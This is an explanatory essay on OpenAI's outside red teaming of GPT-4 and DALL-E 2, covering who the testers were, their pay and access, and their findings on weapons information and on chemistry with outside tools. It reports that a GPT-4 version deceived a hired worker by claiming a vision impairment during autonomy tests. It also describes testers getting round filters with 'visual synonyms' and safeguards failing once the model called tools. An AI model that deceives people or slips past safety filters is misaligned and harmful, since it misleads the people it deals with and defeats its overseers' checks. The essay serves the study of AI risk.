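# OpenAI's outside expert testers for GPT-4 and the Red Teaming Network

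## What red teaming is and why OpenAI brought in outsiders

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to write from an enormous body of text. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. In the months before, OpenAI gave more than 50 outsiders early access to the model and asked them to find out what could go wrong with it. Their fields included chemistry, computer security, law and education. In September 2023 the company built on this practice by creating a standing pool of testers, the Red Teaming Network. Much of what the public knows about the first group comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document describing the model's risks, tests and safeguards at release.

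### A borrowed word

OpenAI calls this kind of testing red teaming. The system card borrows an existing definition of it as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by dedicated teams that try to think and act like an attacker. The term came to AI from computer security, where a red team tries to break into a company's network so that the company can close the gaps before a real intruder finds them. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum describes red teaming as a military tool that was not meant for wide use in private business.

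Red teaming a language model is mostly typing and reading. A tester writes the kind of request that a malicious user might send, reads the answer, and tries another wording if the model refuses. The tester then sends the company a written record. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the record usually includes the prompt and the answer, the category of the problem, a rating of how serious it is, and the tester's reasons for the rating. The paper calls one bounded round of this work, aimed at a particular model or risk, a campaign.

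The burglar comparison fits language models poorly, though, because an intruder either gets into the network or does not, while a model can give an endless range of answers, and people disagree about which are harmful. OpenAI acknowledged the poor fit in its footnotes. It associated red teaming with attacks on an organisation's own defences, and also described stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unusual cases and failures that could do harm. The outside experts did some of each. OpenAI called all of it red teaming, for simplicity and because it had already used the term with them. It added that it was working towards clearer terms, "especially to avoid false assurances".

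A few dozen specialists red-teamed GPT-4, each exploring one area of what the model could do. People could reasonably mistake "we red-teamed it" for a claim that the model had passed a test, especially if they know the phrase from security and picture professionals attacking a system until it withstands them. A harmful answer proved that the model could give one, but a tester's failure to get one showed very little, since the next wording might have worked. Neither result showed how often ordinary users would meet the problem. OpenAI wrote that it had cherry-picked the system card's examples, that the exercise did not cover every possible risk, and that it wanted firmer measurements of how common such behaviour is. To get them, it built evaluations, which are repeatable tests in which staff give the model prompts designed to draw out, say, hate speech or advice on self-harm, and count how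 often the answer is unacceptable.

OpenAI had still not adopted clearer terms six months later, when it named its pool of testers the Red Teaming Network. The announcement repeated the footnote almost word for word, including the promise to do so, and credited the advice to a 2023 paper by the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf. By then, "red teaming" covered open-ended exploration of what a model can do, attacks on its safeguards, automated attacks by other language models, and even a tester's opinion of how serious a known flaw is.

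Later still, OpenAI dropped the attacker from its definition of red teaming, in effect changing the definition to fit the practice. In its response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was drafting guidelines for AI testing, OpenAI defined red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Lama Ahmad, the 2024 paper's first author, likewise said in an OpenAI talk, *Red Teaming AI Systems*, that the probing covers normal use as well as hostile use.

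Outside critics object more to how heavily companies rely on red teaming than to the term itself. Brian Chen, director of policy at the think tank Data & Society, told IEEE Spectrum that red teaming can find vulnerabilities and help fix them when done well, but that it doesn't address other problems. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI also write that red teaming is no panacea, and that it needs thresholds set from outside and some way to hold people accountable for the risks that testers discover.

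### What the staff could not judge

GPT-4 will attempt nearly any task, so it can go wrong in many more ways than a program that does one job, whose makers usually know most of its possible failures. Paul Röttger, who builds tools for detecting hate speech and tested the model for OpenAI, told the technology outlet Sifted that "the risk surface is massive" for this reason. He expected unknown risks to emerge as more people used such models.

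Most employees can recognise a slur, but they are less able to judge a proposed chemical synthesis or a paragraph on Kenyan contract law. GPT-4 writes all of these in the same fluent, confident prose, and OpenAI counts convincing but subtly false text among the model's main limitations. A reader without the training cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Wrong legal advice hurts the person who relies on it, while a recipe for a poison is most dangerous when it is right. A tester therefore has to know whether the chemistry works and whether the answer gives a would-be poisoner anything they could not quickly find in a library. OpenAI gave much the same reason for bringing in experts, saying that they let it test high-risk areas where judging the model's behaviour takes expertise, along with new risks that were poorly understood.

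OpenAI counted lived experience as expertise, along with domain knowledge. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, questioned the model in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers, as Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team* for the Financial Times. A team that worked only in English would have missed this. According to Forbes' *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Red Team Hackers* (2023), OpenAI hired Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, to look for stereotypes against Africans and Muslims. Knowing how such prejudice is expressed probably matters more for that job than legal training.

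OpenAI chose the fields mainly because earlier models had shown risks in them or because users were increasingly interested in them. That interest probably explains why the list included education and healthcare as well as nuclear risks.

Ahmad and colleagues give further reasons for using outside testers. New kinds of model arrive before there are reliable benchmarks for them, and a curious person can find problems that no test covers yet. Testers can also try to get around a model's mitigations, OpenAI's word for anything that reduces a risk, including refusal training, monitoring and usage rules. The last reason is that outsiders make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This reason is the weakest for GPT-4 because, although the testers did not work for OpenAI, the company picked them, paid them and controlled what they could see. Ahmad and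 colleagues also say that OpenAI's internal teams generally decide first what to test, since they know the model best, and that outsiders can then expand or refine the list.

### The precedent of DALL-E 2

OpenAI had done this before on a smaller scale. Ahmad and colleagues date its external red teaming to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI had made only preliminary risk assessments of two older models, GPT-3, which writes text, and Codex, which writes computer code.

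OpenAI let vetted companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) recalls that its reporter asked Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team in 2021 whether that made sense. Agarwal, later a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied that the research and the commercial use had so far run in parallel and that "maybe that should change for future models".

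Outside testers changed how OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which went further than repairing a filter. In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red team the system. One of their main suggestions was to open it only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did. The preview began in April. Vox put the number of people with access at about 400, a mix of employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists, none of whom could use it commercially. In May, Joanne Jang of OpenAI announced that the company would admit up to 1,000 new people a week, so the tightest limit lasted about a month. A beta followed in July.

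The testers also got past OpenAI's defences against sexually explicit pictures. They used what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which are descriptions of permitted things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system.

Other faults remained after the exercise. OpenAI's risk document illustrated the system's gender and racial bias with pictures of lawyers and flight attendants, and the company went ahead with the preview with the bias still present. Researchers had created another problem when they filtered sexual content out of the training data, because DALL-E 2 then produced fewer images of women in general. OpenAI later added a technique for prompts that mention a person without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, the technique made users 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse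 backgrounds.

Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, told Vox that one argument for releasing the system anyway was that contact with real users teaches things nobody can predict. He also said some researchers were keen to release it because they saw competitors catching up. So outside testing at OpenAI began as a step toward a release the company already wanted.

Almost anyone can spot nudity or a stereotype in a picture, but testing GPT-4 called for different people. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the testing priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether a model might act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, its next image system, OpenAI again looked mainly for people with experience of misleading images and bias.

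### Which GPT-4 the testers saw

OpenAI usually trains its GPT models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text. The result is called the base model. Someone who types a question into a base model may get an answer or more questions, because a list of questions is also likely text.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Usually, people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the better ones. A second model learns from those judgements to predict how highly people will rate an answer. Training then adjusts the language model, in many small steps, to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters reward only helpfulness, the model will tend to help with a harmful request as readily as with any other, but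 it learns to refuse if they also reward refusals where they are due.

OpenAI's system card compares two versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-early was trained to follow instructions and had only minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public, had further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI left out the base model because the experts had trouble using it to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. OpenAI doesn't explain further, but the reason may be that a base model is trained to continue text. A chemist with a question would first have to learn to write it as the opening of a document that the answer would naturally complete. She could ask GPT-4-early directly, and it rarely refused to answer.

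The experts also had access to earlier versions of GPT-4-launch, whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI describes the work as a loop that starts with a guess about where the worst risks lie, followed by testing in those areas, adjusting, adding a layer of protection and testing again. It does not list the finished GPT-4-launch among the versions the experts saw, and the adversarial testing it reports for that version, dated 10 March 2023, was internal.

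The version a tester used affects how to read what they later said. A finding about GPT-4-early shows what the model could do with almost no safeguards, and the released product may have refused the same request. A tester who saw the answers improve was also using a version that the public never used. Ahmad and colleagues describe the general trade-off. Early access lets a developer learn what a model can do before adding safeguards, but some of the results will be obsolete once the model changes, and early snapshots do not always give representative answers. Testing later, with the safeguards on, shows which risks remain. For GPT-4, OpenAI did some of both, but only for text. The system card did not cover image input or custom fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use.

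### Chronology

OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022 and continued into the autumn. Sifted reports that the company approached Röttger that autumn, and Forbes reports that it hired Gollo a month before the launch of ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November. The date of the Network's announcement comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023), and the other dates come from OpenAI's documents and the press reports above.

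| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | OpenAI invites 23 outside researchers to red team DALL-E 2 |
| April 2022 | The limited preview of DALL-E 2 begins |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts to recruit outside experts to test it |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI conducts internal adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 19 September 2023 | OpenAI announces the Red Teaming Network and opens applications |
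| 1 December 2023 | Applications to the Network close |

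## How the experts were recruited, paid and bound to confidentiality

OpenAI decided which dangers it wanted to test, then chose people for their earlier research or experience in the relevant fields. The system card lists 13 main fields: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety (policing abuse on online platforms), disinformation and misinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education, and healthcare.

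The card's bibliography gives some idea of what counted as research. It includes a 2021 paper that Maarten Sap co-wrote on how efforts to make language models less toxic can harm minority groups, and a 2021 report on automated disinformation by Andrew Lohn and others. Sap and Lohn both later tested GPT-4, so to some extent OpenAI was hiring people whose warnings its staff had already read.

Published work and relevant jobs are easy to check, but choosing experts by them misses people who know a harm only from living with it. OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. It thought this had probably affected how they interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour.

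OpenAI also wrote that its way of finding researchers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already think about most. This seems to me the most serious admission, because outsiders are most useful for finding risks the staff have not thought of. A tester recruited from an American university, for example, may not know about a type of fraud that is common in Lagos or Manila, and would then be unlikely to test for it.

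OpenAI also designed, built and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view, and had not tested them thoroughly in other languages. It expected mistakes as a result, such as a filter marking a sentence as hateful when people in another culture would not take it that way. The largely English-speaking group of testers was poorly placed to catch those mistakes, with the exception of Pakzad, who worked in Farsi.

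### The people on the list

OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name at the end of the GPT-4 system card but didn't say where they worked. Murgia interviewed more than a dozen members of the group for the Financial Times and gave affiliations for 14, as of April 2023.

| Institution | Country | Testers and their subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | US | Sara Kingsley (online labour markets), Maarten Sap (toxic model output) |
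| Universitat Politècnica de València | Spain | José Hernández-Orallo (evaluating AI), Lexin Zhou (socially beneficial AI) |
| Georgetown University, Center for Security and Emerging Technology | US | Heather Frase (AI in intelligence work, tests of defence systems) |
| Harvard University, Berkman Klein Center | US | Aviv Ovadya (AI's effects on society and democracy) |
| University of California, Berkeley, and the Center for AI Safety | US | Dan Hendrycks (AI safety) |
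| University of Rochester | US | Andrew White (computational chemistry) |
| College of Marin | US | Anna Mills (teaching of writing) |
| Oxford Internet Institute | UK | Paul Röttger (online hate speech) |
| Council on Foreign Relations | US | Lauren Kahn (AI in military systems) |
| Taraaz | US and Iran | Roya Pakzad (technology and human rights) |
| TripleOKlaw | Kenya | Boru Gollo (law) |
| Waymark | US | Nathan Labenz (video software) |

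The other 27 are Steven Basart, Sophie Duba, Cèsar Ferri, Gavin Hartnett, Jake Hecla, Alice Hunsberger, Rajiv Jain, Dan Kaszeta, Noam Kolt, Eric Liddick, Andrew Lohn, Andrew MacPherson, Sam Manning, Mantas Mazeika, Yael Moros, Jimin Mun, Yifan Peng, Ciel Qi, Alex Rosenblatt, Wout Schellaert, George Shih, Muhammad Shoker, Melanie Subbiah, Bryan West, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Akhila Yerukola and Xuhui Zhou.

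The table fits OpenAI's description of its own bias. Ten of the 14 worked at universities or colleges, and 11 were wholly or partly based in the US or the UK. Murgia calls Gollo the only African tester. None of the 14 worked mainly on nuclear or biological risk, although OpenAI lists both among its fields. The people who tested for those dangers are probably among the other 27 or were never named. These 14 are also the testers who were willing and able to talk to a newspaper, which is usually easier for academics than for company or government employees.

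A tester's listed affiliation can leave out a second interest. Murgia lists Röttger as a doctoral student at Oxford, while Smith (2023), in the Sifted interview *'The risk surface is massive'*, introduces him as co-founder and chief technology officer of Rewire, which makes a tool for detecting toxic content. Both descriptions could be right. His company gave him experience that OpenAI wanted and a commercial reason to care about how people see the problem of toxic text.

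### Two ways in

OpenAI says it reached out to researchers and professionals, and Röttger joined this way. The two testers from Valencia, a professor and a junior researcher, worked at the same research institute, and two others came from Carnegie Mellon. OpenAI may have found some testers through others it had already recruited, though it does not say so.

Nathan Labenz joined by a different route, according to his November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* He says he first got the model as a customer. OpenAI was about to feature his company, Waymark, on its website as an early adopter, and one evening in August 2022 it emailed him access to the model that later became GPT-4. He was so struck by it that he asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI let him into the one it was running.

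He does not fit the stated criterion very well. By his own account, he knew little about the standard tests for language models when he started, and his business was making videos. But he had used OpenAI's models for real work, which turned out to matter a good deal because many of the specialists apparently had very little such experience.

His story also shows that OpenAI had given GPT-4 to at least one business customer the same month it began recruiting safety testers. The email encouraged him to use the preview to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products". Commercial use and safety research were still running in parallel, which Agarwal had thought in 2021 might need to change. This time, though, the commercial use was private, and the public had to wait until March.

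### How many there were

OpenAI says it worked with more than 50 experts, and Murgia puts the number at 50. The acknowledgements name 41 people. Labenz remembers about 30 participants and thought only half of them were engaged.

Labenz's figure of thirty is the easiest to explain. He tested the model for about two months and left the project some weeks before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. OpenAI was still approaching people that autumn, and Murgia describes the testing as lasting six months, so thirty could be about right for October but too low for the whole project. Labenz doesn't say how he counted, and he may not have seen everybody because he worked almost entirely alone.

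The gap between 41 and "more than 50" is harder to explain. Some testers may have asked OpenAI not to name them, as people who work in government or defence might. OpenAI also treated the work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, as part of its expert red teaming, but the acknowledgements list only individuals.

Another possibility is that OpenAI included people who commented on drafts. It separately thanked 14 of them, including Khlaaf, whose advice on terminology it had promised to follow. One of the 14, Sam Manning, is also on the list of testers. Adding the other 13 to the 41 testers gives 54, which is indeed more than 50. This may well be a coincidence, and commenting on a draft is a different job from testing a model.

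The count of 41 may differ from the count at GPT-4's release, because OpenAI has edited the card since March 2023 and could have added or removed names. In the current copy, OpenAI thanks a software engineer, Shane Jones, for reporting a fault involving DALL-E 3, which had not yet been released when GPT-4 came out. The same 41 names appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but this is weak confirmation because OpenAI attached the card to that report.

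Just before listing the forty-one experts by name, OpenAI states that taking part in the red teaming "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. This protects the testers, because a reader who saw their names at the end of a safety document could easily assume that they had all approved the launch. Several told reporters within weeks that they had serious reservations about where the technology was going. OpenAI still benefited from the names, because they showed that it had asked serious people to examine the model.

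### Hours and pay

Each tester spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, according to Murgia. Most of those she interviewed received about $100 an hour, a rate she attributes to multiple interviewees. OpenAI gives no figure in the card. Labenz, who worked unpaid, heard the same rate from others and thought there might have been a cap on hours, but he was unsure. A cap could explain why the range stops at 40.

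If 50 people each worked 10 to 40 hours, they gave OpenAI between 500 and 2,000 hours of outside expertise, which would cost $50,000 to $200,000 at $100 an hour. The table repeats this calculation for the other head counts. These figures are only rough illustrations, because they assume that OpenAI paid everyone, which it did not, and that the people Murgia interviewed worked about as many hours as the rest.

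| Number of testers | Total hours | Cost if OpenAI paid all of them $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 to 1,200 | $30,000 to $120,000 |
| 41 | 410 to 1,640 | $41,000 to $164,000 |
| 50 | 500 to 2,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 |

Two thousand hours is about what one full-time employee works in a year. If the hours for 50 testers were divided evenly among the 13 fields, each field would get between 38 and 154 hours, or roughly one to four working weeks for all of cybersecurity or all of healthcare. "More than 50 experts" sounds like a larger effort than this, though a specialist can learn a lot about a model in a week, and OpenAI's own staff were testing it too.

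Murgia wrote that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours, but Labenz, a volunteer she lists among her interviewees, says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, which is around 700 hours. If his estimate is right, he put in more time than 50 testers working the minimum would have done together. Either Murgia left him out of her range or she had a different figure for him.

At this rate a tester earned between $1,000 and $4,000, which is not much for a professor or a lawyer and seems unlikely to have bought a favourable opinion. Early access probably mattered more to many of them. A researcher who studies language models gained months of experience with a system that almost nobody else could use, and OpenAI decided who would test the next one.

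OpenAI disclosed more about the pay and conditions of another group, the workers who label and rank the model's answers for training. It says in a footnote that they receive a market wage, can refuse any task they find unpleasant, have ways to raise objections, and get mandated breaks if they handle disturbing material. The footnote does not mention the expert testers, although some of them were deliberately prompting the model to produce violent text and advice on self-harm.

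### What they could say, and when

OpenAI's card, Labenz's essay and the interviews by Murgia and Smith do not mention whether the GPT-4 testers signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids signers to reveal what they learn. OpenAI probably required one, since companies usually do before showing outsiders an unreleased product, but these accounts don't establish whether it did or on what terms. The Red Teaming Network's published terms refer to NDAs, but they date from September 2023 and cannot show what the earlier group signed.

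Testers were clearly expected to keep quiet before the release, since OpenAI removed Labenz from the project after hearing that he was talking to people outside the company. The secrecy seems to have worked fairly well. When Labenz consulted friends in AI safety research that autumn, rumours about GPT-4 were widespread, but none of his friends had heard a credible summary of what it could do.

Testers began speaking publicly almost immediately after the release. Smith's interview with Röttger appeared on 22 March 2023. That month, Ovadya also spoke on the radio about his time on the red team, in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*. Murgia's article, with its dozen or more interviews, followed on 14 April. On 4 May, the Future of Life Institute released *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4* (2023), a podcast with a chapter of about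 16 minutes on Labenz's testing.

The testers also raised concerns in public. Ovadya argued that this kind of testing had to go further, and White told Murgia that the model had helped him with dangerous chemistry. Hendrycks said that AI systems needed much more robust safety evaluations before they had the power of the internet. So if the testers had signed an NDA, either it ended at the release, it allowed such comments, or OpenAI gave them permission. The public accounts do not show which. OpenAI had also published the testers' names, which made them easy for reporters to find.

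Still, testers can have reasons for silence that are not in any contract. Labenz told his story in full only in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. His interview on the subject for the 80,000 Hours podcast is dated 22 November. In the essay, he says he had kept quiet about one criminal use that had worked on every version of GPT-4 until then because he did not want to make it popular. He had also worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, a concern that the expiry of an NDA on launch day would not have removed.

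The missing terms matter mostly for the months before the release, when a warning could still have led to changes. It is unclear whether testers who found something alarming were allowed to consult a colleague or report it to a regulator, or whether they could keep their records. The public never had access to GPT-4-early, so if testers had to hand over or delete their transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI can now check what they found.

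### Access to the model

Labenz gives the most detailed description of what a tester received. The first version he used tried to satisfy any request, however vicious, and he says OpenAI had trained it to be "purely helpful". This version matches the GPT-4-early described in the system card. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers another version with "-safety" in its name and told them to expect it to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. Labenz found that it did not always refuse.

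OpenAI's note to the testers called this version an "engine", the company's word for a model that programmers could select in its developer tools. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so at least some of the testers were probably using those tools. White connected GPT-4 to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, so that it could use information it had not learned in training. Murgia calls these connections plug-ins. White was therefore testing GPT-4 combined with these sources, and a model that can look things up may be more dangerous than the same model on its own.

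According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, researchers at the Alignment Research Center could use several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and they never had access to the version that OpenAI released. That version had improved in ways relevant to their tests, so their results may understate what it could do.

The testers also knew little about OpenAI's plans. Labenz says all they heard about the launch was that it would not be soon and that their version was not the final one. He did not know that Microsoft researchers were carrying out their own broad study of GPT-4, and he writes that he probably would not have worked nearly as hard if he had. Secrecy between testers leads people to repeat each other's work, or to leave gaps because they assume someone else is covering them.

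It is unclear how much technical information the testers received about the model. In the technical report, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how the training data was built, citing competition and safety. OpenAI planned to share further details with "additional third parties" who could advise it on how much to disclose. The word "additional" implies that some outsiders already had such details, but OpenAI does not say whether they included any testers. Most testers would not have needed the details, since a lawyer, for example, can judge legal advice without knowing the model's size.

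### Instructions

Labenz writes that OpenAI's team gave the testers little direction, coaching or feedback, and no real advice on good practice. In his view, most of the other testers had little or no skill in prompt engineering (wording a request to get the best work from the model), and so repeatedly underestimated GPT-4.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. If it first writes out the steps of a problem, it can build on them and is more likely to reach the right result. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. Labenz says GPT-4 worked this way by default, but that many testers worded their prompts in ways that prevented it. For instance, a tester who demands a one-word answer to a hard chemistry question keeps the model from writing out the steps. She may then report that it is bad at chemistry, when a user who let it write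 out the steps would get a correct and possibly dangerous answer.

OpenAI knew about the effect of chain-of-thought prompting, which its staff used when they measured GPT-4 on school mathematics problems. In the system card, OpenAI warns that such prompting can produce sudden jumps in what a model can do, and says that developers should explicitly allow for this in their internal safety tests. Writing a short guide to prompting would have taken very little effort compared with the experts' testing. If Labenz is right that the experts never got one, some of the reassuring results from the early rounds deserve less trust than the alarming ones.

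That is one person's view, however, and he was comparing others with someone who spent nearly all his waking hours on the model. Röttger's experience sounds more orderly. He worked on harmful content, told OpenAI when the model produced it, and tried the same prompts again after the company made changes. Smith reports that the model then refused. The refusals gave Röttger a form of feedback, though not from a person.

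The testers' subjects suggest some division of labour. Mills looked at whether students would learn less, Frase at whether the model could help criminals, and Kahn at cyberattacks on military systems, all subjects close to their existing work. OpenAI had chosen the broad areas in advance, but it is unclear from the accounts whether it also assigned each person's questions or let the experts follow their own interests. With only 10 to 40 hours each, most of them probably had little time to explore anything else.

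## What the experts tested and what they found

OpenAI published the testers' results in the system card as short summaries, usually a paragraph or two for each subject. The card omits how many people worked on each subject, how many questions they asked and how they scored the answers. Its examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often the model failed. Interviews with the testers add some detail about what they did, but almost no numbers.

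### Weapons of mass destruction

OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 could help someone develop, acquire or spread nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI doesn't say which testers worked on this, but *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) reports that the group included experts in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads. The GPT-4 system card contains few specific examples on weapons. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with this part of the work, said the aim was to inform well-meaning readers without helping bad actors.

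The testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and OpenAI says the information was no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that a key source of risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow. Someone using a search engine has to find the relevant documents and make sense of the technical language. GPT-4 did much of that work in one answer, even if every fact in it was already online.

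The search-engine comparison is the closest thing to an experiment in the card's account of weapons, but it was loose. "In some cases" could mean two questions out of five or two out of fifty. The testers picked the questions themselves and may have picked ones that suited the model. If a tester researched a question with a search engine first, she would already know the answer when she turned to GPT-4, and would finish faster whatever the model wrote. OpenAI doesn't say whether different people used the two methods or whether it varied the order. Gaulkin writes that no one rigorously tested GPT-4's speed against other methods.

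The testers also differed from the people OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI thought the model's information would be most useful to individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training, whereas the testers were specialists. Specialists can often recognise a wrong answer at once, but a novice might spend weeks acting on it, so the hours the model saved a specialist are a poor guide to how much it would help a novice.

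According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could describe the common routes to such weapons, recount successful past attempts and suggest vulnerable public targets. It could alter some biochemical compounds already described online, including ones that could harm whole populations, and identify mutations that change a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Testers also thought its feedback might help a would-be attacker, for example by pointing out weaknesses in a plan for acquiring materials. It gave useful information about equipment, rented facilities and suppliers, including companies more likely to break American export rules.

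Other answers would have hindered an attacker. They were often too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained factual errors that could delay or ruin the work. Longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and the model was more likely to be vague or wrong when testers asked for instructions with several steps. It also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. The wrong answers often sounded convincing. These failures seem at odds with the claim that using GPT-4 saved hours without reducing accuracy. It may be that the timed questions asked for facts and most of the failures came from requests for instructions, but OpenAI doesn't say.

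OpenAI points out that even with a correct answer from the model, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licensing rules often make hard to get. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, was glad that OpenAI had said so. He told Gaulkin that the model didn't seem to supply the scientific steps that come after acquiring the materials, such as developing an agent and finding a way to distribute it. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge and, like Lim, isn't on OpenAI's list of testers, was more worried that the model could shorten an attacker's research, though he doubted that research was the biggest obstacle.

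The testers assessed what the model could do. OpenAI says their work was not meant to estimate how likely anyone was to use it to develop such weapons. How much any time saved matters depends on whether people capable of building a weapon were short of time, and even a small saving could matter a great deal to someone who was close to building one.

OpenAI later returned to biological threats in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The Edge Singapore reported that these early tests found "at most" a slight risk that GPT-4 would help people create such threats. That sounds more reassuring than the card, but The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* notes that the study looked only at access to information and did not test whether anyone could use it. The model also had no tools, such as internet search, and tools had made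 a large difference in the chemistry tests.

### Chemistry and outside tools

Andrew White, the Rochester chemist, had already used an OpenAI model to write scripts for software that displays molecular simulations. In August 2022 OpenAI was looking for people who worked on both language models and chemistry, a group he later called "a very short list". More than two years after his testing, he described it to Nathan Labenz, a fellow tester, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*.

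White changed his mind about the model twice. When he first asked it how to make a chemical weapon, it gave steps that looked convincing, and he was "a little bit spooked". He then drew the chemical structures and traced the atoms from one step to the next. Every atom that goes into a real reaction has to end up somewhere, but the model's steps broke this rule, so White concluded that the chemistry was made up. For about two months after that, he thought there was little to worry about. A tester without his training might have stopped at the first impression and reported that the model was far more dangerous.

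He changed his mind again in late November or early December, when he connected GPT-4 to outside tools. OpenAI describes a similar test in the card without naming the tester, but the details match White's account. On its own, a language model can only produce text. In this test, the instructions listed several programs and told GPT-4 to write down its reasoning, then the name of a program and its input. Other software ran the program and added the result to the text. GPT-4 then wrote its next step using that result, repeating the process until it reached an answer.

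The programs could search scientific papers and the web, look up a molecule's structure, check whether a compound was for sale and propose modified versions that a chemist could realistically make. GPT-4 was bad at moving atoms around itself, but with these programs it could instead decide what to look up and which program to use next, which it did much better. White told The Cognitive Revolution that he made good progress once he restricted the model to using tools and stopped letting it edit molecules freely.

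OpenAI's published example used a leukaemia drug. The task was to find a compound with similar properties, modify it so that no patent covered it, and buy it. GPT-4-early first searched the literature for drugs that act on the same target. It then tried to modify one of them but got an error, because it had given the program a name instead of a structure, so it looked up the structure. This recovery matters as much as the search, because a system that stops at its first error needs a person watching it.

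The tester used the tools to find alternative compounds that were for sale and tried to buy one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address rather than a home address, yet the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI didn't know whether the supplier had recognised the buyer as a university researcher or the delivery was a mistake. It took the episode as a sign of some friction in buying chemicals. But this was one order from one supplier by a genuine academic, so it doesn't show what would happen if a stranger ordered something hazardous. OpenAI also says that someone could use the same approach to find substitutes for dangerous compounds. This is plausible, but the leukaemia example doesn't test it.

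Murgia reports a more alarming result in the Financial Times. She writes that White used GPT-4 "to suggest an entirely new nerve agent". According to her article, he told the newspaper that he had used the model with plug-ins to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, and that the chatbot found a place to make it. However, OpenAI states in its section on weapons that testers "could not successfully compel the model to engineer new biochemical substances".

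Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's sentence may apply only to GPT-4 without tools, or "biochemical" may exclude the kind of compound White was working on. Suggesting a molecule is also less than engineering one. And if White used the set-up described in the card, a separate program proposed the changes to the molecule, so OpenAI might not have credited GPT-4 with the invention. But OpenAI doesn't define its terms, and none of these explanations appears in either account.

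Murgia quotes White on the model making chemistry faster and more accurate, and on the "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry", but not on the compound itself. When Labenz later asked him about his time on the red team, White described the invented syntheses and the success with tools, but did not mention a new weapon. Neither Murgia nor OpenAI reports that anyone made the compound or confirmed that it was toxic. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether testers got a new weapon-like substance out of GPT-4, and it is unclear from the public evidence which is right.

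White's wider point about tools has better support. He said that the safeguards OpenAI was building at the time "had no influence whatsoever" once the model was calling tools. This is one tester's recollection of an unfinished version, but there is a plausible reason for it. The model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises it as harmful, and searching for a similar compound and then checking a catalogue looks much like ordinary drug research. In a comment published by the University of Rochester, White predicted that language models were "about to be stapled to every tool in chemistry".

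The Alignment Research Center also gave GPT-4 tools, to see whether it could make money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. OpenAI reports that the early versions were ineffective at this, although one deceived a hired worker by claiming to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The center's later *ARC Evals new report* found that GPT-4-launch completed three more tasks than GPT-4-early, but still concluded that casual users who could not fine-tune the model were highly unlikely to get it close to replicating autonomously.

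### Cybersecurity

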